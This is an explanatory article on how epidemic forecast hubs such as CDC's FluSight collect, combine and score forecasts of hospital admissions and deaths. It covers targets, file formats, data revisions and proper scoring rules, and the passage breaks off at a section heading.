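# Epidemic forecast hubs: how forecasts of hospital admissions and deaths are collected, combined and scored

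## What a forecast hub is and how the present ones arose

An epidemic forecast hub is an ongoing project in which many teams forecast the same quantities, such as next week's hospital admissions for influenza in each US state. The teams use the same file format and deadline, and they submit before anyone knows the outcome. The hub's organisers combine the submissions into a single forecast, called the ensemble, and publish it. Later they score every forecast against the figures that hospitals report. The longest-running hub is FluSight, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in 2013. Similar hubs now cover COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV, a winter virus most dangerous to infants and old people) in the United States, and respiratory diseases in Europe.

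A forecast hub sets in advance which quantities teams forecast, when they submit and how their forecasts are scored. A team working alone makes these choices itself, and can decide afterwards how to measure its own success. Schienle (2026) writes in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that hubs make comparisons between models meaningful because every prediction is time-stamped and follows a standard format. This uniformity also lets organisers combine the forecasts into ensembles, which have often proved more robust than single models.

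### One week at FluSight

The example below uses a current week from FluSight's 2026-27 round. The steps come from CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the written rules for last season. The numbers come from CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), whose dates fit the weekly calendar in those rules.

American hospitals must report their laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), a CDC reporting system. CDC releases the figures on Wednesdays. On Wednesday 2 December 2026, the latest figures covered the week ending Saturday 28 November. Under last season's rules, teams have until 11 pm Eastern Time on the same Wednesday to add the new week to their data, rerun their models and submit their forecasts.

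CDC labels each round by its reference date, the Saturday after the deadline, which in this case was 5 December. The horizon is the number of weeks between the reference date and the end of the week that a team is forecasting:

last day of the forecast week = reference date + 7 days × horizon

Teams forecast horizons 0, 1, 2 and 3, where horizon 0 is the current week. The forecast for horizon 0, called a "nowcast", is still a real prediction, because on Wednesday night the week has three days left and its official figure is a week away. Since the horizons overlap from one round to the next, teams forecast the same week several times. For example, the week ending 19 December had horizon 3 in the last round of November, horizon 2 in the round of 2 December, and horizons 1 and 0 in the two rounds after that.

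The organisers then combine the forecasts. In the 2 December round, 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts that CDC could use for at least one place. The resulting ensemble forecast between 14,200 and 53,300 national admissions for the week ending 19 December. For comparison, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) puts the highest weekly count of last season, a moderate one, at more than 40,000. CDC warns that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes and that patchy reporting could make the new forecasts less valid. In 33 states, and in the country as a whole, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week.

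On the normal calendar, the first admissions figure for the week ending 19 December appears on 23 December, and anyone can then compare it with the forecast. CDC does its formal evaluation after the season ends, comparing each model's score with that of a baseline, a simple reference forecast that carries the previous week's number forward. Last season's forecasts ended on 20 May 2026, and CDC published the evaluation on 30 September.

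### Median, interval and quantile

Hubs ask for probabilistic forecasts, in which the forecaster spreads probability over the possible outcomes, because readers can't tell how far to trust a single number such as "200 admissions". Hubs collect these forecasts mainly as quantiles. A quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome will stay below with a stated probability.

Suppose a team is forecasting next week's influenza admissions in a small state and submits these five quantiles (the numbers are invented):

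| Probability that the outcome is lower | Admissions |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 |
| 25% | 170 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 75% | 240 |
| 97.5% | 350 |

The middle value, 200, is the median, which means the team thinks the outcome is as likely to fall above it as below. The team gives a 25% chance to anything under 170 and another 25% to anything over 240, so the range from 170 to 240 is the 50% prediction interval. The 95% prediction interval is 120 to 350, with a 2.5% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 2.5% chance that it falls above.

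Suppose the state reports 260 admissions, which is outside the 50% interval but inside the 95% interval. This doesn't by itself show that the team forecast badly, because about half of all outcomes should fall outside well-calibrated 50% intervals.

The published forecasts also give a median and a range. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave a median of about 3,600 national COVID-19 admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a range from 2,500 to 5,800. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 for the week ending 10 October, so CDC described the median as suggesting a decrease. But the top of the range was 2,000 above the last reported figure, so the forecast also included a sizeable increase. The November forecast in CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) had a median of about 2,000 and a range from 1,200 to 3,000, when the last reported figure was 1,200. The whole range was at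 or above the current level, so "increase" was a fair summary of the forecast. A reader who sees only the median or CDC's summary of it cannot tell that only the COVID-19 range included changes in both directions.

Forecasts also differ from scenario projections, which look similar on a chart. A forecast predicts what will happen, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen if listed assumptions held, for instance about how many people accept a vaccine. The organisers of the RSV Scenario Modeling Hub recommend short-term forecasts for following the current situation and guiding the immediate response, and long-term projections for longer-term decisions.

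### What kinds of model the teams use

CDC sorted 39 models into four types for its last evaluation. *Statistical* models extend patterns in past data, such as the recent trend or the usual shape of a season, without representing how infection spreads.

*Mechanistic* models divide the population into groups and calculate how people move between them as the virus passes from person to person. Predictive Science, a company that submits to FluSight, uses groups for susceptible, infectious, and recovered or hospitalised people. Its modellers let the basic reproduction number (how many people one case would infect if nobody were immune) change over time, and they fit the model to reported admissions.

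*Machine learning* models learn how the past relates to the future from many examples, and the modeller assumes little about the form of that relation. One Health Trust, the research organisation behind *Respiratory Illness Forecasts*, trains neural networks in two stages. The first network condenses past hospital admissions and related variables into an internal summary, and the second turns that summary into a probabilistic forecast of future admissions.

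An *ensemble* model combines other models. The term can refer to a hub's combined forecast or to a single entry, because a team may submit an ensemble of its own. Columbia University and the California Department of Public Health, for example, both have entries with "ensemble" in the name, and the FluSight ensemble combines these with all the other entries.

Hubs accept all four types because no single type has consistently been the best, as Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, a review of ten seasons of submissions.

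### From a prize contest to standing hubs

Many people were forecasting epidemics in the early 2010s, but there were no clear standards for evaluating models and almost no coordination between them, Reich recalls in the 2023 talk *Supporting modeling hubs across the globe*. Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later built much of the hubs' infrastructure. The talk quotes a 2014 review by Chretien and colleagues, who found accuracy hard to compare because forecasters used different methods, predicted different outcomes and reported different measures.

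CDC held a competition, the "Predict the Influenza Season Challenge", which invited academic and private researchers to forecast the 2013-14 season. The first prize was $75,000, according to The Scientist's *How Bad Will the Flu Season Get?*. CDC no longer offers prize money, but teams have continued to take part. It has run the challenge every season since, except 2020-21, when there was little influenza to forecast.

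According to Hines and colleagues, the evaluated forecasts until 2019-20 were of influenza-like illness, a set of symptoms such as fever and cough that a doctor records without a laboratory test. COVID-19 causes the same symptoms, so after 2020 this measure was no longer a rough guide to influenza. When the challenge resumed in 2021-22, the new target was laboratory-confirmed influenza hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber, León and colleagues, 2024) reports that 26 teams took part over the first two seasons with that target.

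The pandemic also spread the format beyond influenza. According to *Who we are*, a page by the developers of the infrastructure, the Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with CDC in early 2020 to build the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub from systems designed for the influenza challenges, and other groups later adapted the infrastructure. CDC's *Behind the Model* dates the agency's support for the hub to March 2020. European hubs followed, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's counterpart to CDC, now leads them. Its forecasting hub for respiratory viruses, RespiCast, opened in November 2023. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report by modellers from several countries, highlights the new modelling hubs in the United States and Europe as an example of the cooperation that the pandemic prompted.

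Since the emergency ended, the American hubs have become more alike. CDC now runs the COVID-19 hub and, according to its *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, changed the rules to match FluSight's. Both hubs have a Wednesday deadline, cover the same span of weeks, and use hospital admissions data from NHSN. But COVID-19 forecasting runs all year, and a team that submits forecasts for a location must include hospital admissions. FluSight's rules for last season made every target optional and also invited forecasts of the timing and height of the season's peak. CDC's *RSV Forecast Hub* describes the same cycle for the RSV season, with submissions from September to May in 2025-26. All three hubs follow the standards of the hubverse, a set of open-source data formats and software tools that *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* introduces. A new hub can use these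 tools instead of writing its own.

Flu MetroCast, the newest American hub, collects forecasts for cities, counties and regions, because state totals can hide what is happening locally. In most places the forecast areas are clusters of counties that share hospitals. According to epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines*, the target is the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza, except in New York City, where it is the percentage due to influenza-like illness. Teams submit by 8 pm on Wednesdays, three hours before the other hubs' deadline.

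Hubs also depend on the supply of data. In MetroCast's first season, the US government shutdown of October and November 2025 interrupted the federal release of emergency department figures, so epiENGAGE had to plan for an opening round with only New York City, which publishes its own data. FluSight also started late that autumn. CDC had planned to begin on 15 October, but the season's evaluation covers forecasts only from 22 November.

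### Who runs, supplies and reads the hubs today

Public health agencies run most of the hubs. CDC's Influenza Division coordinates FluSight, and other parts of the agency coordinate the hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. Flu MetroCast is run by epiENGAGE, a team at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that works within a CDC network. Some hubs are far smaller, such as the German one that Schienle describes, which ran eight models for its two main targets, visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospitalisations for severe ones.

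Hospitals report the admissions data that the forecasts use. When the US government suspended mandatory reporting in 2024, it left a gap from late April to the end of October in the admissions record that CDC displays. University groups make up most of the current FluSight list, among them Carnegie Mellon, Columbia and several teams at Northeastern. The list also includes Google, the California health department, CDC's own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and at least one person working independently. Participation has grown from 34 teams over the whole of last season to 43 groups in the single week of 2 December.

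The forecasts are meant for public health officials, hospitals and the general public. Since 2017 FluSight has reviewed its forecasts and planned new targets with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, whose members track disease for state and local health departments. Most other readers probably see the forecasts second-hand. For example, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) of 30 November included the FluSight range for the week ending 12 December, 10,900 to 41,400 admissions, among key points that also covered virus types and vaccination advice.

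CDC says such forecasts can inform where to send antiviral drugs, how to allocate staff and beds, and when to remind people to get vaccinated. A national range that wide would not help a hospital manager plan next week's rota. The manager needs the state forecast, which FluSight also publishes, or better still a forecast for the hospital's own area, which MetroCast's organisers set out to provide.

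## Choosing the targets and collecting the forecasts

Organisers can only score forecasts of something that somebody counts, and this rules out much of what people would like to know about an epidemic. The number of infections is an obvious example, because most infected people never take a test. For a weekly hub that covers every US state, a good target has five properties:

- Somebody measures it every week.
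- Every state reports it.
- All states use the same definition, so that a difference between Ohio and Texas is not just a difference in counting.
- The figures come out soon enough for teams to use them in the next forecast and for organisers to score the last one.
- It matters to the people who plan hospital care.

The main targets so far have each fallen short somewhere.

| Target | Hub and period | Who counts it |
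|---|---|---|
| Share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, with season onset, peak week and peak height | FluSight, until 2019-20 | Doctors' practices and clinics |
| COVID-19 cases | Original US COVID-19 hub, until February 2023 | States |
| COVID-19 deaths | Original US COVID-19 hub, until March 2023 | States |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | Original hub until May 2024, then CDC's hub | Hospitals |
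| Laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions | FluSight, since 2021-22 | Hospitals |
| Influenza share of emergency department visits | FluSight, since 2025-26 | Emergency departments |

### Influenza-like illness and the shape of a season

FluSight's early targets came from ILINet, a network of practices and clinics that tell CDC what share of their patients have influenza-like illness. CDC's *Forecast Targets* sets out seven numbers that teams forecast in 2015-16 for the country and for each region. Four were the ILINet percentages one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The other three described the whole season:

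- *Start week*: the first of three consecutive weeks in which the percentage is at or above a baseline that CDC sets for each region.
- *Peak week*: the week with the highest percentage.
- *Peak intensity*: that highest percentage.

CDC had practical reasons for each target. Doctors who know that the season has started can suspect influenza sooner and give antiviral drugs early, when they help most. Hospitals that know when the peak will come can plan staffing around it.

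These seasonal targets are hard to score well. A region has only one peak a year, so even a full season gives organisers few outcomes to test forecasts against. Small data revisions can also change the start week. Suppose the baseline is 2.1% and a region reports 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4% in successive weeks. The season starts in week three. If late reports raise the second figure to 2.1%, the start moves to week one, and a good forecast becomes a bad one.

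The weekly percentage was steadier and had a long history for models to learn from. But its definition includes illness caused by viruses other than influenza, and it doesn't directly show how many beds a hospital will need.

### COVID-19 cases, deaths and admissions

When the original US COVID-19 hub opened in spring 2020, deaths were the best available target. Every state counted them, and Johns Hopkins University collected the counts daily. Tests were scarce, so a state's case count depended on how many people it could test as well as on how many were ill. There was no national series of hospital admissions. The series that the hubs use now starts on 8 August 2020, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, a data guide from the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University.

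Deaths also lag behind infections by several weeks. This makes them easier to forecast, because the cases that states have already reported help predict later deaths. It also makes them less useful to hospitals, which have usually already cared for the patients by the time their deaths are reported.

The hub dropped its targets one at a time. According to its website, COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the ensemble forecasts ended on 20 February 2023 for cases and 6 March 2023 for deaths. CDC's pages give later dates for the end of the public death forecasts, 9 March in *COVID-19 Forecasts* and 13 March in *COVID-19 forecasts* (2023).

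By then, data were becoming scarcer. Johns Hopkins, whose counts the hub had used to score case and death forecasts, closed its tracker on 10 March (Fox 7 Austin, *Johns Hopkins shuts down COVID-19 data tracking hub after 3 years*, 2023). The Shaman Lab at Columbia University stopped its own case projections that month because, according to its *Shutting down our COVID-19 data visualization and mapping tools* (2023), nobody was systematically collecting the data it needed. From May, states no longer had to report new cases to CDC, according to Axios' *CDC changes COVID data reporting as public health emergency ends* (2023). CDC still collected mortality data for its own analysis, so deaths could remain a forecast target, but hospital admissions now served the same purpose sooner.

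Hospital admissions were the only target left when the original hub stopped taking submissions on 1 May 2024. The hub CDC runs today does not collect forecasts of deaths.

### Confirmed admissions and the emergency department share

Laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions have been FluSight's main target since 2021-22 and avoid most of the shortcomings of the earlier measures. A positive test separates influenza from other illnesses, hospitals in every state report to the same federal system, and the count is close to what a hospital has to plan for.

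After the switch to admissions, Delphi's modellers had only a few years of data to train on, whereas their influenza-like illness data went back to 2000. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) reports that the Delphi team discarded the first two seasons of admissions data because the pandemic had distorted them, which left two usable seasons. For influenza, the team also rescaled older surveillance data and treated them as extra observations of admissions.

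Last season CDC also accepted forecasts of four other influenza targets. In order of priority, they were the emergency department share, the direction of change, the peak week and the peak height. For the direction of change, a team spreads its probability over five categories, from "large decrease" to "large increase". CDC compares admissions per 100,000 people in the forecast week with the rate in the last week of data available before the forecast. The thresholds between categories are the same in every state. A change of fewer than ten admissions always counts as "stable", because in a small state it could easily be due to chance. The two peak targets are based on those from 2015-16 but are now measured in admissions. CDC asks teams to keep submitting them after the peak seems to have passed, even if that means putting a probability of 1 on the week with the highest count so far.

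The emergency department share is the fraction of emergency visits in a given week and place that end with a diagnosis of influenza. The data come from the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP), a CDC system that collects emergency department records. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) notes that reporting is voluntary but that many hospitals send their records automatically, which keeps the numbers fairly stable.

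Missing reports also affect a share less than a count. If a fifth of a state's hospitals fail to report, its admissions count drops by about a fifth, which looks like a fall in influenza. The share hardly changes if the missing hospitals resemble the rest, because they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. However, a manager cannot work out from a share alone how many beds to prepare.

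CDC added the new target partly because, as it told teams, it wanted to be able to switch its public forecasts to emergency visits if the admissions data or the forecasts of them got worse. Few teams have submitted forecasts for it so far, and only seven groups contributed to the emergency department ensemble in the last week of May 2026.

These targets all measure illness or death after it has happened, rather than the behaviour that leads people to catch or avoid infection. The later discussion of behavioural data covers the reasons.

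### When the data change or stop

Weekly admissions figures can change after their first release because some reports arrive late, which is called backfill. According to *A Retrospective Evaluation of Backfill Estimation Models for Influenza, COVID-19, and RSV*, NHSN, the reporting system behind the target, has released preliminary data on Wednesdays and an updated version on Fridays since November 2024. FluSight's deadline is on Wednesday night, so teams work from the preliminary version. Shemetov and Weber found that some later revisions were "massive", naming New Hampshire, Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri for influenza.

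Delphi also measured how much the revisions affect forecasts. For its *Season summary 2025*, the team ran one of its influenza models twice over the 2024-25 season, once on the data available each week and once on the data as later corrected. The model scored about 20% better with the corrected data. The gain came while admissions were rising and around the peak, with almost none while they were falling. This is one model in one season, and no team could have had the corrected figures in time, but the result suggests that a good part of a forecaster's error comes from not knowing the current level of admissions. In another analysis, Delphi found that emergency department data have smaller and more regular corrections, and predict the final admissions figure better than the first admissions release does. A team can therefore use emergency visits to correct its starting point even if it never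 forecasts them.

A gap in mandatory hospital reporting began on 1 May 2024. Hospitals could still report voluntarily, but CDC warns that those figures may be incomplete or unrepresentative. The original COVID-19 hub stopped accepting submissions on the day the gap began, although CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023, later updated) attributes the pause to infrastructure work. Delphi built a reserve model that could forecast admissions without any recent admissions data, in case hospitals' reports did not arrive in time for the start of the next influenza season.

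A hub can also stop collecting forecasts while the data keep arriving. FluSight submissions paused in late January 2025, during the new US administration's hold on mass communications by federal health agencies. Connecticut Public (2025) quoted a public health researcher's protest that the hold kept CDC from publishing its weekly scientific bulletin, and Scientific American's *Urgent CDC Data on Influenza and Bird Flu Go Missing* described missing influenza analyses. Neither report mentions forecasts, so the link between the hold and the pause in submissions is inferred from timing. Teams cannot fill such a gap afterwards, because forecasts must be made before the outcome is known.

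Other data faults are small and local. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* left out the forecasts for Massachusetts from 9 December 2023 because of doubts about the quality of the data. The exclusion applied to every model, so it was not designed to favour any of them. But organisers need to publish such decisions, as CDC did, because they make them after seeing the forecasts and the outcomes.

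### Which version counts as the truth

Since the figures keep changing, organisers have to decide which version to score against. Suppose a state first reports 180 admissions for a week, corrects this to 230 two days later, and reports 240 by the end of the season. A forecast of 235 would be off by 55 against the first figure but only 5 against the last.

CDC scores forecasts against later data rather than the first release. Using the first release would be quick, but it would reward teams for guessing which hospitals would report late. For the 2023-24 season, CDC used the version published on 3 May 2024, two days after the last submissions. For last season's direction-of-change target, it specified the finalised rates at the end of the season and encouraged teams to allow for uncertainty in the figures as first reported. Teams are therefore forecasting the number after late reports are in,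 which may differ a good deal from the one published the following Wednesday.

Fixing one version of the data by date lets anyone who repeats the calculation get the same scores. But counts for a week in December can be revised for months before the cut-off, and those for a week in April for only days. The 2023-24 cut-off also came too early for the last round. The forecasts that teams submitted on 1 May were all for weeks ending after 27 April, and data published on 3 May could not include a full count for any of those weeks.

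Even the final version counts only the admissions that hospitals reported. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026), from the middle of last season, lists 25 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week. If some of the missing hospitals never reported, the "truth" data for those states stayed too low, and a forecast that matched the real number of admissions would have looked too high.

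### One row of a submission

For the round of 7 January 2026, which had a reference date of Saturday 10 January, each team submitted a file with that date and the names of the team and model in its title. Each row holds one number and the labels that identify it. The row below is an example with an invented value.

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| reference_date | 2026-01-10 | The Saturday after the deadline |
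| target | wk inc flu hosp | New influenza admissions in one week |
| horizon | 2 | Two weeks after the reference date |
| target_end_date | 2026-01-24 | The last day of the forecast week |
| location | US | The whole country |
| output_type | quantile | The kind of number in the last column |
| output_type_id | 0.75 | The probability that belongs to the quantile |
| value | 46000 | The forecast |

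The forecast week ends on 24 January, which is 10 January plus 7 days × 2, using the formula in the previous section. The team thought there was a 75% chance that the final count for 18 to 24 January would be no more than 46,000 admissions. CDC published an ensemble range of 18,100 to 64,300 for the same week.

The team was forecasting further ahead than the horizon number suggests. On 7 January the latest figures covered the week ending 3 January, so a horizon of 2 was three weeks past the data. Horizons 0 to 3 therefore cover the four weeks after the latest reported week. Teams may also submit horizon -1, the week that hospitals have just reported. CDC does not score it because preliminary figures for that week are already public, but it can show that a model's starting point is wrong.

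A full quantile forecast has 23 rows like this one, one for each probability: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other 22 pair up into 11 prediction intervals, the widest of which should contain the outcome 98% of the time. A team that covers the country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico at all four horizons submits 53 × 4 × 23 = 4,876 numbers a week for this one target. Admissions must be whole numbers. Locations other than the country have two-digit codes, such as 25 for Massachusetts.

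Before its first forecast, a team also submits a metadata file that describes the model. In CDC's 2023-24 round, the file covered the methods, whether the model was itself an ensemble, and whether CDC should include it in the FluSight ensemble. CDC then sorted the models into types, partly by searching these descriptions for words such as "SIR" (a standard mechanistic model) or "neural", and asked the teams to check the result. The labels in CDC's comparisons of model types therefore depend on how accurately the teams described their models. Because teams submit only the model's output and a description, readers of the archive can see what each model predicted but often cannot rerun it.

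### Bins, quantiles and trajectories

In FluSight's influenza-like illness seasons, teams gave a probability for each of a fixed set of ranges, called bins, instead of quantiles. For the small state in the previous section, where the team's median forecast was 200 admissions, a bin forecast might assign 1% to fewer than 100 admissions, 49% to 100–199, 40% to 200–299 and 10% to 300 or more.

Bins are easy to read and can describe a forecast of any shape, including one with two separate peaks. They worked well for a percentage that stays within a narrow range everywhere, but they work badly for counts, because if bins were fine enough for Wyoming, California would need thousands of them. Quantiles avoid this problem because the organisers fix the probabilities and each team supplies the admissions numbers, which can be as large or small as the place requires. However, quantiles lose some detail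 at the extremes, since a team cannot show how high it thinks admissions could go beyond its 99% quantile.

Hubverse, the shared standard for hub files, leaves out bins. Its *Model output* explains that a hub can get the same information from cumulative probabilities (the chance that the outcome is at or below a given value), and that flexible rules about which bin a boundary value belongs to would complicate the software. Hubs can still collect probabilities for categories, and FluSight does so where the outcome is a label or a date, as with the direction of change and the peak week. Each format needs its own kind of score, which the next section explains.

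Neither bins nor quantiles show how one week relates to the next. Suppose a hospital can cope with 500 influenza admissions over two weeks, and a model gives each week an even chance of 100 or 300. If the two weeks always match, the total is either 200 or 600, and the hospital has a 50% chance of being overwhelmed. If one week is always high and the other low, the total is always 400 and the hospital can cope. The bins and quantiles for each week are the same in both cases.

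Sampled trajectories keep the connection between weeks. The team runs its model many times and submits each run as a possible future, with the same sample number on all its weeks. To find the chance of more than 500 admissions in total, a hospital adds up the weeks within each run and calculates the share of runs that exceed 500. Last season CDC accepted trajectories as a pilot and required exactly 100 for each combination of place and horizon. It asked teams not to produce them by drawing random numbers from their quantiles, because the weeks would then have no real connection.

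Organisers also have to choose what the runs link. hubverse's *Sample output type* shows how a hub can ask for samples that link horizons, places or virus variants, and how the software checks that the sample numbers match across the right rows. FluSight asks for samples that link weeks. Estimating the chance that three neighbouring states would all be overwhelmed at once would require samples that also link places. The software checks only the numbering, so a team could number unrelated draws correctly and still pass. This is presumably why CDC also asks teams to describe how they made their samples.

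### One standard for many hubs

The example row uses the layout of hubverse, which a consortium of academic developers and researchers started in 2022 and FluSight adopted for the 2023-24 season. Its central idea is to keep a hub's rules in a file that a computer can read. The organisers list the allowed targets, places, horizons and probabilities there, mark which are compulsory, and set the dates between which teams may submit. In one hubverse example, teams must forecast influenza admissions for the whole country one week ahead, and may add forecasts for five states, three more weeks and deaths.

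The software compares every submission with this file. It checks that each entry has the right type and stays within simple limits, for instance that an admissions count is not negative. Under further checks, a forecast for a state should not exceed the state's population, and the probabilities in a category forecast must add up to 1.

Teams submit their forecasts through GitHub, a website for sharing files and code that keeps every past version. At CDC's COVID-19 hub, a staff member reviews each new model's metadata by hand, and the team names the people who may submit for it. After that, a forecast from one of those people goes into the hub automatically if it passes the checks, so a small staff can handle dozens of files late on a Wednesday. The checks do not catch a forecast that is well formed but wrong, such as one in which a team has swapped the numbers for two states of similar size.

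The shared layout also lets a program written to combine or score one hub's forecasts work for the others. About two dozen hubs use the layout, including some that the European, Australian and Californian health authorities run or use, according to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. The layout's developers think the original COVID-19 hub could have opened earlier in the pandemic if these tools had existed.

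The designers also list drawbacks. Setting up a hub still takes technical skill, most of the tools are in the programming language R, and the documentation is only in English. These barriers make the system harder to adopt in poorer countries, where infectious disease does the most damage. Changing a hub's rules later can also make its old and new files incompatible. A hub that starts with only quantiles may store the "output_type_id" column as numbers. If it then adds a peak-week target, that column must also hold text labels, and the software may be unable to open the old and new files together. The designers advise organisers who are unsure to store the column as text from the start.

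### Why the forecasts have to be on file in advance

GitHub records when each forecast arrives in the hub and whether anyone later changes it. FluSight also keeps a copy in public cloud storage, where anyone can download it without an account. By June 2025 this copy held about 13.8 million rows from 70 models, and hubverse's archive of the 2015-2020 seasons held another 29 million. Outsiders can therefore repeat CDC's evaluation from the original submissions.

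The dated record prevents several practices that make modellers' forecasts look better than they are, often unintentionally. The most obvious is forecasting a figure that is already known. Organisers keep the deadline ahead of the official figure even when a holiday moves the schedule. For the reference date of 27 December 2025, CDC's COVID-19 hub extended the deadline to Monday 29 December. The week at horizon 0 had ended by then, but its admissions figure had not yet been published.

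It is harder to notice when a test uses data that did not exist on the forecast date. A modeller who tests a new method on past seasons will normally download the corrected data, which include revisions made after that date. Delphi's experiment with corrected data shows how much this can matter. A forecast that a team submitted in real time can only have used the data available then.

Teams also improve their models as they go, and afterwards remember the improved version. Delphi began the 2024-25 influenza season with a plain average of three simple models and had moved to a quite different mixture by mid-January. Its COVID-19 forecasts did poorly, and Shemetov and Weber trace much of this to the first week, when a simple model based on past seasons overestimated admissions in states that turned out to have no winter wave. The hub's archive keeps that week's forecasts and counts them against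 the team, whereas a paper about the final model could have left them out.

Teams can still choose which places and weeks to forecast, and CDC's guidance for an earlier FluSight round allowed them to withhold forecasts they thought were badly calibrated. This makes sense if the aim is a useful public forecast, but two teams' averages may then cover different weeks, some harder to forecast than others, so organisers need rules for incomplete submissions when they compare models. Submissions on a public GitHub page may also be visible before the deadline, so a team that submits near the deadline could in principle look at the others' forecasts. Its own forecast would then be less independent, though the team still wouldn't know the outcome.

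## Scoring a single forecast

Once hospitals have reported, organisers score each forecast with a formula that compares it with the outcome and produces a single number. A good forecast sometimes scores badly because the outcome was unlikely, so organisers average scores over many places and weeks. The choice of formula matters because teams adjust their models to score well, and under some formulas a team can improve its average by submitting a forecast it doesn't believe.

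### Proper scores

A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected result. The expected result is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each one.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes a score that fails this test. Each week, a surveillance system estimates the probability p that an outbreak has occurred. Its score is p if there was an outbreak and 1 − p if there was none, so higher is better. Suppose an epidemiologist believes the probability is 70%. The table shows the expected score for four probabilities they could report, under this "linear" score and under the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

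| Reported probability | Expected linear score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | minus infinity |

Under the linear score, the epidemiologist does best by claiming certainty, as does anyone whose belief is above 50%. A health department that used this score would therefore receive only forecasts of 0% and 100% from people who understood it. With the logarithmic score, the epidemiologist does best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

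Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, calls it "hedging" to submit something other than one's belief in order to score better. Propriety also matters when nobody hedges. A proper score gives the best expected result to a forecast that matches the true probabilities, whereas an improper score can give a better average result to a forecast that doesn't.

### FluSight's logarithmic score

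The logarithmic score, or log score, suited FluSight's early seasons because teams submitted a probability for every bin:

log score = ln(probability of the bin that contains the outcome)

A team that gave a 30% probability to the week in which the season started scores ln(0.3) = −1.20. The best possible score is 0, for giving that week 100%, and each halving of the probability lowers the score by another 0.69. How the team spread the remaining 70% doesn't affect the score.

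CDC altered this score in two ways. The first was to count near misses. In an early season, the rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* also counted the probabilities of the bins on either side of the outcome. In CDC's example, a team gives 20% to week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46, and the season starts in week 45. The team scores ln(0.6) = −0.51 instead of ln(0.3) = −1.20. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes the same rule. For the 2016-17 to 2018-19 seasons, according to *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, CDC counted five bins on either side when scoring forecasts of the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness. Those bins were 0.1 percentage points wide, so any probability within about half a percentage point of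 the outcome counted in full. This version is called the multibin log score.

The organisers used a tolerant score because they wanted to measure accuracy that matters in practice, and the difference between 3.4% and 3.6% hardly matters to a health official. A tolerant score also changes less when late reports move the official figure by a bin or two.

The multibin score is improper, meaning that a team can sometimes expect a better score by reporting something other than what it believes. The organisers had already acknowledged this in print, and Bracher worked out what a forecaster could gain. Suppose a team is sure the peak will fall in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks each equally likely. If it reports this honestly, it scores 0 when the peak falls in week 4, because all three probabilities count. If the peak falls in week 3 or 5, only two thirds of the probability counts and the score is −0.41.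 The expected score is −0.27. If the team instead claims to be certain of week 4, it scores 0 in all three cases.

The report with the best expected score can also put the peak in a different week from the one the team thinks most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a team gives a 60% chance to week 2 and smaller chances to weeks 3 to 6. Its best report under the multibin score puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5, and nothing on week 2, which raises the expected score from −0.42 to −0.26. A health official reading that report would expect the peak a week later than the team does.

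This is because the multibin score is, apart from a constant, the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is shared equally between that bin and its neighbours. The ordinary log score is proper, so the team gets its best expected score when the blurred forecast is as close as possible to its belief. To achieve this, it submits a forecast sharper than its belief.

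Bracher tested whether this mattered outside small examples by taking the national forecasts that the Los Alamos National Laboratory team had submitted in 2016-17, treating them as the team's beliefs, and computing the report with the highest expected score for each. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For the percentage one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability near the outcome from 74% to 83%. Scores on the other targets rose by 0.03 to 0.07. Many of the altered forecasts were spikes separated by gaps, which no official could have used. The test covered only one team in one season, but that team was among the best, and the alterations needed no knowledge of the outcome.

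Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose. Modellers are more likely to do it unintentionally, because they often choose the settings that would have scored best in past seasons, and under an improper score this can push a model towards overconfidence.

### The cut-off at −10
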